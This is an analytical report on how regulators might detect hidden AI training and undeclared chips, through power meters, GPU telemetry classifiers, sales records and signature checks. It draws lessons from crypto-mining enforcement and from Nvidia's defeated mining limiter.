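Wasil and colleagues go further and suggest using a site's energy use to estimate how much computing it has done. They expect such rough measurements to reveal only large violations. The estimate also assumes that the authority knows which chips are inside. Sensors attached to a machine that an inspector has already found can measure much more.

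### Internet traffic

An internet provider needs the destination address of each packet of data to deliver it, and can also record the packet's size and when it was sent. Encryption hides the contents, so the provider can tell that a customer downloaded 16.5 GB from a particular server on Tuesday evening, but not what the data was or why the customer wanted it. If the customer uses a virtual private network (VPN), the provider sees the VPN company's address instead of the server's.

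A 16.5 GB download could be Qwen3-32B or a large game update. A download from a site that mainly hosts AI models would suggest that the customer has a model, though millions of people have lawful reasons to download one. Once downloaded, the model can run without any network traffic. Even if the owner uses it remotely, a typical written reply takes up less data than a photograph.

Training in one building also produces little outside traffic, because the chips exchange huge amounts of data over the site's internal network. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the outside connection carries only occasional transfers, such as datasets and software updates, which a careful operator can eliminate.

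Training spread over the internet is more visible. At the highest upload speed in the Covenant-72B run, a participant could send almost 1 GB in each exchange of updates, nearly seventy times a day. An internet provider could notice such regular bursts, but would still have to distinguish them from the large scheduled uploads of online backups and security cameras.

### Sales and customs records

Records of who bought the chips can in principle identify a single device, whatever the building looks like, but they usually lead to an owner rather than an address.

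Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

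The limit is very loose. A million chips in one place would use about a gigawatt, four times as much as the computing equipment at Omaha, and would be easy to spot from above. The satellite test could not detect the same chips if they were spread across a thousand buildings with a thousand chips in each.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that customs officers could look for countries that import far more GPUs than their declared data centres need. Banks could also report unusual purchases of AI hardware. To avoid detection, buyers might use shell companies, older chips or chips made in their own country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds that the records of firms supplying data centres with other specialised equipment could reveal a site even if there were no records of the chips.

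Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new AI chip went onto a register at the factory and stayed there, the authority would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the system began. That is probably the best argument for tracking chips instead of buildings, but their analysis leaves out consumer GPUs. The authority would have to keep searching for gaming cards indefinitely, because shops sell them to the public every day and even the Tustin declaration left out the serial number.

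### Why most alarms would be false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, if what it looks for is rare enough. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a region's 1,000,000 homes contain undeclared clusters. A detector catches 99 per cent of the clusters and has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, so it wrongly flags one in every hundred homes without a cluster.

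- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are right: 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = 0.98 per cent

About one alarm in a hundred is correct, so investigators would have to check 10,098 homes to find 99 clusters, and the law might not allow them to search on this evidence.

Suppose a second detector with the same accuracy checks only the homes that the first one flagged, and its errors are independent of the first detector's.

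| | Homes with clusters | Ordinary homes | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All homes | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Alarm from the first detector | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Alarms from both | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Alarms from both and a third like them | 97 | 1 | 99% |

A less accurate second signal that catches 90 per cent of the clusters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary homes would leave 89 true alarms and 500 false ones, so about 15 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct.

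These improvements depend on the detectors making different mistakes. An electricity meter and a thermal camera often make the same ones, because the power that goes into a building mostly comes out as heat. A home with a large kiln would trigger both. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 98 true alarms and 5,000 false ones would remain, so only 2 per cent would be right. Combining the meter with a record of sixteen AI chips delivered to the address would work much better, because people with kilns don't usually order AI chips.

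Real searches for electricity theft are easier than the search in the example because the target is more common. Kommersant's *«Россети Новосибирск» выявили хищения электроэнергии более чем на 200 млн рублей* (2026), a release paid for by a Siberian grid company, reports about 400 cases of theft from checks covering more than 200,000 customers. That is about one customer in 500, compared with one in 10,000 in the example. At that rate, about one in six of the first detector's alarms would be correct.

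False positives are barely a problem for very large sites. If the world has about 1,000 data centres above 10 MW, a 1 per cent false-positive rate means about ten mistakes, and an authority could inspect all ten in person.

### The hunt for cryptocurrency miners

Governments have already spent years looking for Bitcoin-mining computers in ordinary buildings. These machines make trillions of guesses a second in a competition to validate transactions, and the winners earn coins. Mining is legal in Malaysia if miners pay for their electricity and pay their taxes. Many don't, so the state-owned utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), searches for them.

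Malaysia's utility TNB identified 13,827 premises that stole power for mining between 2020 and August 2025, or about 200 a month, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The count excludes any sites TNB did not find. The utility lost at least 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), or about $80,000 per site, which is more than the electricity for one gaming PC could cost over decades.

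*Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (The Star, 2025) describes how investigators combine several methods to find the miners. Drones with thermal cameras fly over shops and abandoned houses, while police on the ground carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Residents sometimes complain about strange birdsong, which turns out to be a recording played to cover the noise of the machines. TNB, Malaysia's main electricity utility, also uses smart meters and a database of suspects.

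The miners adapted by moving between empty buildings and installing heat shields, though they didn't always need these precautions. One group moved into a nearly empty shopping mall on the Strait of Malacca in early 2022 and left only after a TikTok video of their machines went viral.

The raids haven't ended the problem. Cases in the state of Melaka rose from 30 in 2024 to 85 in 2025, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026), though some of the increase may reflect better detection. In May 2026 a deputy minister still put the country's losses at 700 million ringgit a year, according to Malay Mail's report from a raid on a house in Kuantan, *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026).

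Russian grid companies have found much smaller sites than a satellite could. Kommersant's *В Дагестане с начала года выявили 61 факт нелегального майнинга* (2026) describes several illegal crypto-mining farms in Dagestan, in the North Caucasus. Engineers traced one farm of 140 machines, using about 490 kW, after equipment at a substation overheated. Another, with 21 machines using 74 kW, was causing power cuts in neighbouring houses. The grid company found a third, in a flat, after residents complained about the voltage. Across the North Caucasus, the company found 81 farms in the first eight months of 2026 and seized more than 700 pieces of equipment, about nine per farm. At 3.5 kW per machine, nine machines use about as much power as thirty H100s.

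So electricity use can reveal sites much smaller than 10,000 H100s, but in Dagestan it did so because the miners overloaded local equipment or bypassed the meter. Engineers can find stolen power by comparing what a substation sends out with what its customers' meters record. An office that pays for its electricity and has suitable wiring causes neither an overload nor a gap between those figures, so this kind of search wouldn't find the twenty gaming cards in the firm's back room.

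Mining is also easier to prove than AI use. Most Bitcoin mining uses specialised machines that do nothing else, so an inspector who finds a rack of them knows what it is for. Finding a gaming card doesn't show that its owner runs AI on it, because millions of people own these cards for other reasons.

### Who joined the registers

Russia has tried registration as well as raids. Companies and sole traders that mine cryptocurrency must join a register kept by the tax service, but private individuals are exempt if they use no more than 6,000 kWh a month. In February 2026 the tax service counted more than 1,500 registered companies and sole traders and another 4,000 individuals below the limit, according to Vedomosti's *ФНС сообщила о легализации свыше 5500 майнеров* (2026).

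Nobody knows what share of miners that is. Anatoly Aksakov, who chairs the financial markets committee in Russia's lower house, put the total at about 200,000, according to *97% майнеров в России не спешат регистрироваться* on the trade site Miner-World. By his figure, fewer than 3 per cent have registered. A deputy finance minister had estimated about 30 per cent in 2025. The two may have been counting different groups, since Aksakov's total could include many individuals who are exempt from registering. Even so, the tenfold gap suggests that the government can't count unregistered miners.

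Kazakhstan's energy ministry estimated in 2021 that unregistered cryptocurrency miners were using up to 1,200 MW, twice as much as registered ones. Iran has licensed miners since 2019, but in 2025 the head of Tehran province's electricity distributor said that more than 95 per cent of the country's roughly 427,000 mining machines had no licence. These are officials' estimates of an activity that people hide, so none of them is precise. But in all of them a large share of miners was unregistered or unlicensed, and in most it was a large majority.

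A register also needs constant upkeep. According to CNews' *Майнинг охладился* (2026), 65 per cent of the miners Russia removed from its register in the first nine months of 2026 had left voluntarily rather than for breaking the law. An authority can't tell from a departure alone whether the miner has stopped mining or only stopped reporting.

Russia has since added a register of the mining equipment itself, which is the closest existing parallel to a register of AI chips. The Defiant's *Russia Sets Up National Registry to Track Crypto-Mining Equipment* reports that the register will record the type and capacity of each miner's hardware and link them to electricity data, so officials can look for unusually high loads. Electricity data alone wouldn't separate miners from AI companies. ПРАЙМ's *Мощность ЦОДов и устройств для майнеров в России выросла на 24%* (2026) gives one growth figure for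 the combined installed capacity of Russia's data centres and mining machines.

### Constant mining and occasional AI use

A mining machine earns money only while it runs, so its owner has a reason to keep it on day and night. AI training has a similarly constant load for as long as the run lasts. Someone who uses a model for private work might run it for an hour and not again until the next day.

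Whether hardware exceeds Russia's exemption limit of 6,000 kWh a month depends partly on how long it runs. The limit allows a constant load of about 8 kW, so three mining machines like those in Dagestan would exceed it if they ran continuously. Sixteen H100s would use nearly twice the limit if they trained a model all month. The firm's twenty cards would use about 8,300 kWh if they ran continuously at full load, but about 1,900 kWh if they did so for eight hours on each of 21 working days.

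The student's PC would use 48 kWh a month running Qwen3-32B at full load for two hours every evening. The meter would show about the same if the student played a demanding game for those two hours instead.

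## Recognising AI training on a machine under observation

A sensor that takes readings every second, or thousands of times a second, shows how a machine's power use rises and falls as it works, which a monthly electricity total cannot show. In 2026 several researchers used such readings to recognise training and mostly succeeded when nobody had disguised the work. Their results matter most for catching unlawful training at night in the licensed hall.

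### The rhythm of a training run

Training repeats the same step thousands of times. The chip runs a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass), and finally changes the parameters (the optimiser update). Inference needs only the forward pass.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Inference uses only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training must therefore use about three times as much energy per token as inference, and that no disguise can remove the difference without stopping the training. The argument seems sound, but a meter measures energy, not the number of tokens processed, and a chip busy with customers' requests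 may draw as much power as one that is training.

The optimiser update is easier to spot. During the update, the chip mainly moves numbers to and from memory, so its power draw drops briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update was the most distinctive feature of training.

When many chips train one model together, they have to synchronise. About once a second, they switch from calculating at high power to waiting at lower power while they exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on published figures in which power falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange. Because the chips do this in unison, the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them.

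Inference is less regular than training. It starts with prefill, in which the chip reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then moves to decode, in which the chip produces the reply one token at a time, at a speed that depends mostly on memory. A busy service keeps adding new requests and dropping finished ones, so its power draw fluctuates without a repeating pattern.

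Prefill is easy to confuse with training because it is much the same calculation as training's forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 set-ups of inference and other forward-only work on an H100, and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte of data moved. About 35 per cent fell within the range for training. A single measure of what the chip is doing is therefore not enough, and a monitor has to follow the work over time.

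### Two ways to raise an alarm

Scher and Thiergart distinguish two ways of using such measurements. In one, the verifier runs labelled examples of permitted and forbidden work on its own chips and uses the measurements to train a classifier, which is software that tells the two apart. An alarm then means that the work looks like training. The classifier must also work on the operator's chips, which may differ from the verifier's, and on kinds of forbidden work absent from its examples.

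A verifier can also get temporary access to the operator's chips, record the permitted work there, and later flag anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, calls this a signature check. It needs no examples of forbidden work, but an alarm shows only that the chips are running something the operator didn't declare. For example, an undeclared weather simulation would trigger a good signature check but not a good classifier of forbidden work.

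### The card's own sensors

Nvidia's driver lets software read sensors and counters on the card. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the rest of the computer. The readings don't include the model or its data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the card.

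The data came from 1,404 runs, or about 117 GPU-hours, on nine types of GPU, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200. Training accounted for 867 runs, 421 of them disguised, and the largest AI models had 70 billion parameters. Another 352 runs were inference, and the remaining 185 covered scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, video processing and idle cards.

The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of simple decision trees. Given thirty seconds of readings, it separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy and a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent. When trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, it was right more than 99 per cent of the time on undisguised work. A regulator could therefore probably apply it to a new Nvidia chip without first collecting examples from that chip.

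The detection rate fell for some disguised workloads, to 43 per cent in one test. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time, so its success depends largely on whether the regulator or the operator thinks of a new disguise first. For disguised training on several GPUs in one server, the detection rate was at least 99.6 per cent. This is encouraging for regulating large runs, although no test used more than eight GPUs.

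The bigger weakness, which also affects Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence telemetry, is that an operator who controls the server could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will protect and sign them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that stay informative when neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted.

This is less of a problem for a cloud company watching its own customers, because the company controls the system that reads the sensors and the customer usually controls only the programs. Monitoring by cloud companies may be the most practical use of the method. A customer could split a training run among several companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold, and the companies could not add up the total unless each one recognised its part as training.

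### A probe on the power cable

An inspector can bypass the operator's software by measuring the electricity directly. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe, a coil that senses the magnetic field around a cable, to the power supply of one H200 and took about ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling, and 17 open-weight models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters.

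Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models that were not among its examples. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. A slower probe may be enough, since accuracy stayed above 92 per cent when they thinned the data to 38,000 readings a second. They also found that disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent.

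The headline figure comes from a narrow set of recordings, all made on one card. The inference recordings covered only prefill, so they included no examples of a chip generating a reply. The non-AI recordings were mostly of short routines run in a loop, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices, rather than complete programs.

Kimpson later tried two published versions of this classifier on new recordings from the same type of card. One labelled all of the prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of it but missed one hidden training run completely. This isn't a strict retest, because the two laboratories used different equipment and settings, but a regulator's equipment would differ too.

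### Comparing a machine with its declaration

Kimpson's signature check used the same type of card and probe. The declared work was idling, prefill and decode with one model of 168 million parameters, about 1/200 the size of Qwen3-32B. The software was trained only on current readings from that work. It then scored each five-second stretch by how unusual it was, and raised an alarm when at least three of five successive scores exceeded a set limit.

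Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in total. On the test day, training ran in episodes of about five seconds to four minutes, hidden within declared inference. The monitor found all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored. The alarm was already on when 47 of them began, so the median delay of 3.0 seconds is for the other 141.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the card was idle for 8.35 of those hours, generated tokens for only 28.5 minutes, and did no prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during token generation, but with so little data, that is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, the hall's 5,000 chips would produce about 570 alarms an hour, so a usable system would have to combine evidence across chips before sending anyone to investigate.

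Most of those investigations might have nothing to do with training. When the card ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, while a classifier that Kimpson built for the same card raised no alarm. The monitor also flagged a run that performed the computations of training but discarded every update, so no model improved. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation.

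The check can be no more reliable than its reference, the recording of permitted work it starts from. If the reference omits something the operator lawfully does, the alarm sounds whenever the operator does it. When idling was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the card's idle time, so the mistake was obvious. A corrupted reference, however, can make the monitor fail without anyone noticing. Inspectors should therefore witness the recording and later run some training themselves to check that the alarm sounds, though a monitor that passes this test may still miss other kinds of hidden work.

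References may also go out of date. In an exploratory test, a short reference recorded on one day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of decode on other days. The full reference, recorded over several days, flagged 0.6 per cent on the test day. An operator serving dozens of models would need far more recordings, and Kimpson did not test how the work of making them would grow.

### One meter for the whole building

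Monitoring every card in the hall would mean fitting and guarding 5,000 probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked whether one meter on the building's electricity supply could detect a large training run from its once-a-second fluctuation in power draw. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated one. In the simulation, one large job used 90 per cent of the peak computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The task was to tell from the meter readings whether the large job was training or inference.

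The beat's frequency changes during training. Every chip waits for the slowest, so an overheating GPU or a congested link can change the pace for minutes or hours. A test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent of training runs when the beat was steady, but only 23 per cent when its frequency varied moderately.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method for following a faint, drifting tone, which sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers already use. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping slices and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each slice. It then looks for the path through the slices with the highest score:

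score = (total strength along the path − penalty for jumps in frequency) ÷ number of slices

A real training beat drifts slowly, so a path can follow it with little penalty. The random peaks of inference are scattered, and a path joining them would be penalised for jumping repeatedly.

The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages over no more than half a second, which is a modest requirement for an industrial instrument. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, even when the beat varied widely. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1 per cent rate would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Combining the periods over a full day cut the false-alarm rate to roughly 0.1 per cent per run. The day-long test caught 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective disguise. In a small experiment,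 that disguise also required 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

These results come from a model of a data centre. The training half rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real power traces. The meter also detects any regular beat in power use, whatever the cause. A service that processes prompts in large, even batches might produce one, and so might a GPU's own power controls. A battery that smooths the site's load, which the grid operator might want anyway, could hide the beat from a meter outside the building.

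### How much work took place

Recognising training is only part of the problem for laws that depend on its size, such as the EU's AI Act. A hall might be free to fine-tune small models but not to train large ones. The regulator would then need to know how many operations the chips had done. Energy seems an obvious guide, since every operation uses some:

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

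The meter measures only total power draw. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per operation on an A100 and found that it varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format. The overhead also varied, because an idle card draws more power just after heavy work than when it is cold.

Even if a verifier knows the format of the declared work, the card's total energy use cannot rule out substantial undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the most undeclared work that could go unnoticed is between 41 and 116 per cent of what the card could do in the declared format over the same period. The upper figure exceeds 100 per cent because the card can do some other kinds of arithmetic faster. They conclude that power alone constrains hidden computation "only weakly".

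The upper figure would fall to 5.9 per cent if several extra conditions were all met. For example, the verifier would have to repeat the declared work on its own hardware and know how fast the operator's chip was running, which no outside verifier can yet establish. The study covers only one type of GPU, and extending it to a building full of GPUs remains an open problem.

This is consistent with the detection results, because the pattern of the current can show that training is under way even though its total is a poor measure of how much training has been done. A regulator could use a power meter to catch the hall training when its licence allowed only inference, but the meter would be much less help in showing that a permitted run had stayed below the EU's threshold.

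### What the regulator needs beforehand

None of these methods can be used to find an unknown machine. Rahman and Tajdari's method requires reporting software on each server and protected readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's requires access to the card's power cable, and they expect the authority would probably have to monitor the site continuously. The signature check requires a probe and a full declaration. The building meter works only if the authority already knows about the site and the operator cannot interfere with the meter.

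The licensed hall can meet these conditions because a regulator could make a sensor and a declaration part of its licence, which it would not want to lose. The regulator has no such leverage over a firm with twenty unregistered cards. The firm's owner has no reason to install monitoring software and may not know that a regulator would be interested.

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that identifying what a machine is running from power and similar measurements would probably be difficult if a hostile state were trying to hide it, but feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The 2026 experiments give more reason for optimism about monitoring companies that are mostly honest, but none of them tested an adversary with a state's resources, and the hidden training in Kimpson's experiments did not adapt to the monitor.

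### A computer that also plays games

Only Rahman and Tajdari tested gaming hardware. Three of their nine GPUs were consumer cards: an RTX 4050 in a laptop, an RTX 5080 in a desktop and an RTX 5090 rented through a cloud service. They included these to see whether the classifier worked across different hardware, since proposals for governing AI generally leave consumer cards out.

On undisguised work, the classifier was right every time on each consumer card after learning from the other eight GPUs. It did slightly worse when it learned from one card and was tested on different work on the same card, scoring 95.1 per cent on the laptop and 97.6 per cent on the RTX 5090. Classifiers that learned from a single consumer card often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre GPUs. A regulator would need examples from a wide range of cards, and the home market has far more than nine models.

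The experiments also leave out much of what home computers do.

| Activity | Card's own sensors (nine GPU models) | Current in the cable (one data-centre model) |
|---|---|---|
| Running a language model | Tested | Tested |
| Fine-tuning a language model | Tested | Tested |
| 3D rendering | Tested | Not tested |
| Video processing | Tested | Not tested |
| Playing games | None listed | Not tested |
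| Switching between these in one evening | None listed | Not tested |

The most important gap in the evidence is that nobody appears to have published a test of whether a classifier can tell games from AI training. A game draws perhaps 60 or 120 frames a second, and its demands on the hardware change whenever the player opens a menu or enters a new area. Each frame takes much less time than a typical training step on a large model, so a classifier might easily learn to tell the two apart. But it might also confuse training with the slower rhythms of a game loading and saving.

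If the false-positive rate for games were the same 3.06 per cent, the student could expect about seven false alarms in two hours of play, which contain 240 thirty-second periods. The errors would probably cluster, with some games never causing an alarm and others causing one constantly. Either way, the base-rate problem would be severe, because so few gamers would be training anything forbidden.

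A signature check would work even less well in a home. The hall has a short list of uses, but the student would have to declare every game, video editor and browser, and record each one before using it. A new game or a major update could set off the alarm until someone recorded it. Kimpson makes the general point that unusual behaviour is hard to detect when the range of permitted behaviour is open-ended.

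Monitoring the electricity supply would avoid putting software on the student's PC, but the signal is much weaker there. A single card doesn't pause to synchronise with others, and those pauses make the training cycle visible in a data centre's power use. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the reported power of a single busy A100 by only about 0.4 per cent. The same proportion of an RTX 5090's full power would be a little over 2 watts, and a fridge or kettle in the same house may switch on at any moment. A British smart meter normally records consumption once every half hour, but the building meter would need at least 3,600 readings in that time.

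A smart plug on the PC itself would do better. Rahman and Tajdari put one on their RTX 5080 desktop and compared its readings with the card's own. During ordinary work, power at the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for each extra watt the card reported, which suggests that a plug could expose crude falsification of the card's readings. But they used the plug to check the sensors and did not report whether its readings alone could identify training. This method would also depend on the student agreeing to leave the plug in place.

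Even a perfect training detector would miss someone running a dangerous downloaded model, which might be the use of home hardware that matters most. Running a model is inference, and these classifiers correctly report it as not training. Rahman and Tajdari mention a method called WAVE that can distinguish some families of inference with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. But WAVE makes the work take at least thirteen times as long, and knowing which family of model is running doesn't reveal what the user is asking it to do.

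## Why older hardware and software escape inspection

A computer can report on itself only if it runs a reporting program, has a secret key to sign the reports, and connects to someone who can check them. Much of the equipment people already own would fail at least one of these conditions, unlike the recent chips in licensed data centers.

Hardware and software can be "older" in three senses. A chip may predate the keys and firmware that attestation needs. A driver or operating system may predate the duty to report. A model, or the program that runs it, may already be on somebody's disk when a government restricts it.

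| What is old | What an inspector would need | Why it is missing | Can anyone add it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip, such as the A100 | A protected key, and firmware that signs with it | The maker didn't build it in | Not inside the chip, only around or beside it |
| A driver or operating system | A reporting program and a connection | Nobody required one when developers wrote the software | Yes, if the owner installs an update |
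| A downloaded model | A way to find every copy | A copy is an ordinary file and sends nothing | No |

A machine can run old software on new hardware. The hall could run a model from 2025 on this year's chips and pass every attestation check. Some new chips, however, don't support attestation, so an inspector can't use it to check a new RTX 5090 or an A100 from 2020.

### Adding safeguards to a finished chip

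If a chip has no protected memory for an attestation key, loading a key onto it later doesn't help much. The owner could copy the key, and a signature would then no longer prove which chip produced it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares four ways of adding safeguards to AI chips. The preferred design pairs the chip with a separate checking processor in a tamper-resistant case. Building this into the chip or its circuit board gives the best security, but that is impossible for chips that have already left the factory.

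The other three options could work on existing chips. A manufacturer could make the checking processor as a separate part and fit it in a spare expansion slot, or use it to replace the server's network card. That would be quicker and need less help from the chip's designer, but an owner could detach the part more easily. A firmware update would need no new parts, but many chips accept only firmware that their maker has signed. This stops owners from installing their own version, but it also means a regulator would need the maker's help to write one. Ordinary software on the server's main processor is the easiest option to supply, but also the easiest for the owner to change.

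More secure options are less likely to be available for old chips. Cost is also a problem. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, and 5 per cent if regulations required the safeguards. A device that adds 2 per cent to the price of a new chip adds a much larger percentage to the price of a five-year-old chip that has lost most of its value.

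Waiting for new chips to replace the old ones would also take years. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for adding the hardware to all the leading designs. It then takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years from a new generation's launch before the previous one stops being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even then, a chip that is no longer useful for training the best new model can still run last year's model.

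Scher and Thiergart estimate that retrofitting could be faster, but somebody would still have to fit the checking processor to each chip. The data hall's operator could schedule that during maintenance. The owner of an undeclared cluster wouldn't submit its chips for retrofitting, so a retrofit mostly improves the evidence about chips the authority already knows about.

### Software that nobody asked to report

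Old software is easier to fix than old hardware, at least technically. A server set up before Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence has no reporting agent until someone installs and enrols one. Nvidia could instead put a reporting function in its next driver, and every owner who updated would have it.

The owner still has to install the new driver. The old one keeps working, and a machine that never connects to the internet won't receive the update. For example, Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, but PCs running it still start up.

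Companies usually get people to update by offering something that needs the new version, such as a game or access to an online service. That would work on some AI users, since new models often need recent software, but it would work least well on someone who already has a model that does what they want. After a few years, some of the machines still running the old driver would belong to people avoiding inspection. Far more would belong to people who ignore updates, and an inspector couldn't tell the two groups apart by the version number.

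*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that governed hardware attest its compliance at regular intervals, and argues that the scheme can accommodate machines that stay offline. This is plausible for new chips whose operating licences expire even when they are offline. Older chips have no such licence, so their owners lose nothing by keeping them offline.

### Models that nobody can recall

Monitoring everything a model does is possible only if someone knows about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside a data centre and then watching that data centre closely. This could work for a model that its developer has kept private, but not for Qwen3-32B, whose parameters are already public.

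Alibaba could take down the download page or attach stricter terms to its next model. Neither would affect the copy on the student's disk. The developers of the program that loads the model could add a reporting function to the next version, but the student could keep using the current one if it runs without an account or a remote server.

An inspector would need to know which disks hold a copy. A scanner could compare files against a list of fingerprints, but an exact fingerprint doesn't match the rounded and fine-tuned versions that people routinely make for ordinary reasons. The student would also have to install the scanner, the same difficulty as with the driver.

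This matters for proposals that do not regulate consumer cards. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that malicious users could fine-tune and run models on gaming cards, but think this is unlikely to pose a significant security threat because data-centre safeguards would prevent those users from obtaining the parameters of powerful models. That is reasonable for models that developers keep private. But the best open-weight models have recently been only about four months behind the best closed ones, so capabilities below the current frontier are often already available in models with public parameters.

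### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to build gaming cards that distinguish permitted uses from unwanted ones. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to get them. That February, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that was supposed to detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed without affecting games. It also introduced a separate line of processors for miners.

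Nvidia had advantages that an AI regulator wouldn't. It designed both the card and the driver, and it was looking for one well-known calculation. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* called detecting Ethereum "easy enough" but expressed more doubt that a block in the driver would last. A mistake would also have done little harm, since it would only have slowed the card.

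Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining didn't apply to cards it had already sold, which could still mine at full speed. The RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti had gone on sale in late 2020 without the limiter. In May 2021 Nvidia added it to newly made cards of those models and labelled them "LHR", for Lite Hash Rate, to distinguish them from the earlier ones (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*).

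Old software was also a problem. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a developer driver that removed the limiter from some RTX 3060s, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. A later driver restored the limiter, but Nvidia had to sell a revised card to make that driver compulsory, and required the driver only for cards shipped from mid-May. The revised cards had a second-generation limiter, and Gigabyte listed its versions as "Revision 2.0", according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*.

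Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR 'Lite Hash Rate' Series Graphics Cards Official* relayed a claim that nobody could bypass Nvidia's new mining limiter. Techgage reported in May 2021 that some people had already partly bypassed the original one. By May 2022, about fifteen months after the launch, miners had defeated the limiter completely. Ethereum ended mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limiter soon after.

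Nvidia's lock held for fifteen months, which may have been useful to a company trying to get cards to gamers during a shortage. A lock that enforced a safety rule would need to last longer. It would also have to recognize AI work, which is harder because AI work isn't a single calculation. Many recent games run a small neural network to sharpen the picture, so a limiter that slowed all neural networks would slow those games too. A lock built into the hardware might do better than Nvidia's, which failed in 2022, but it would still apply only to cards made after its introduction.

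### How fast the old share falls

The usual reply is that old chips soon stop mattering. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that a scheme doesn't have to cover every chip, as long as it covers the new ones, because the ungoverned share will shrink as governed chips spread. The size of the effect follows from how fast total computing capacity grows:

old share = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the number of months since every new chip began to comply, and T is the number of months total capacity takes to double. If capacity doubles every 10 months, chips made before the rule provide about 8 per cent of it after three years.

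The latest measurement, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, is slightly faster, with new AI computing capacity doubling every 9 months. With T = 9, the old share after three years is 2^(−4), or about 6 per cent.

That measurement covers the capacity sold each quarter, but the formula uses the total in use. The two grow at the same rate only if sales have grown steadily for a long time. According to Epoch AI, quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. After such a surge, the total keeps growing faster than sales for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the total roughly tripled in 2025, which means it doubled about every 7.6 months. Its earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 gives a doubling time of 7 months. A doubling time of nine months is therefore fairly cautious.

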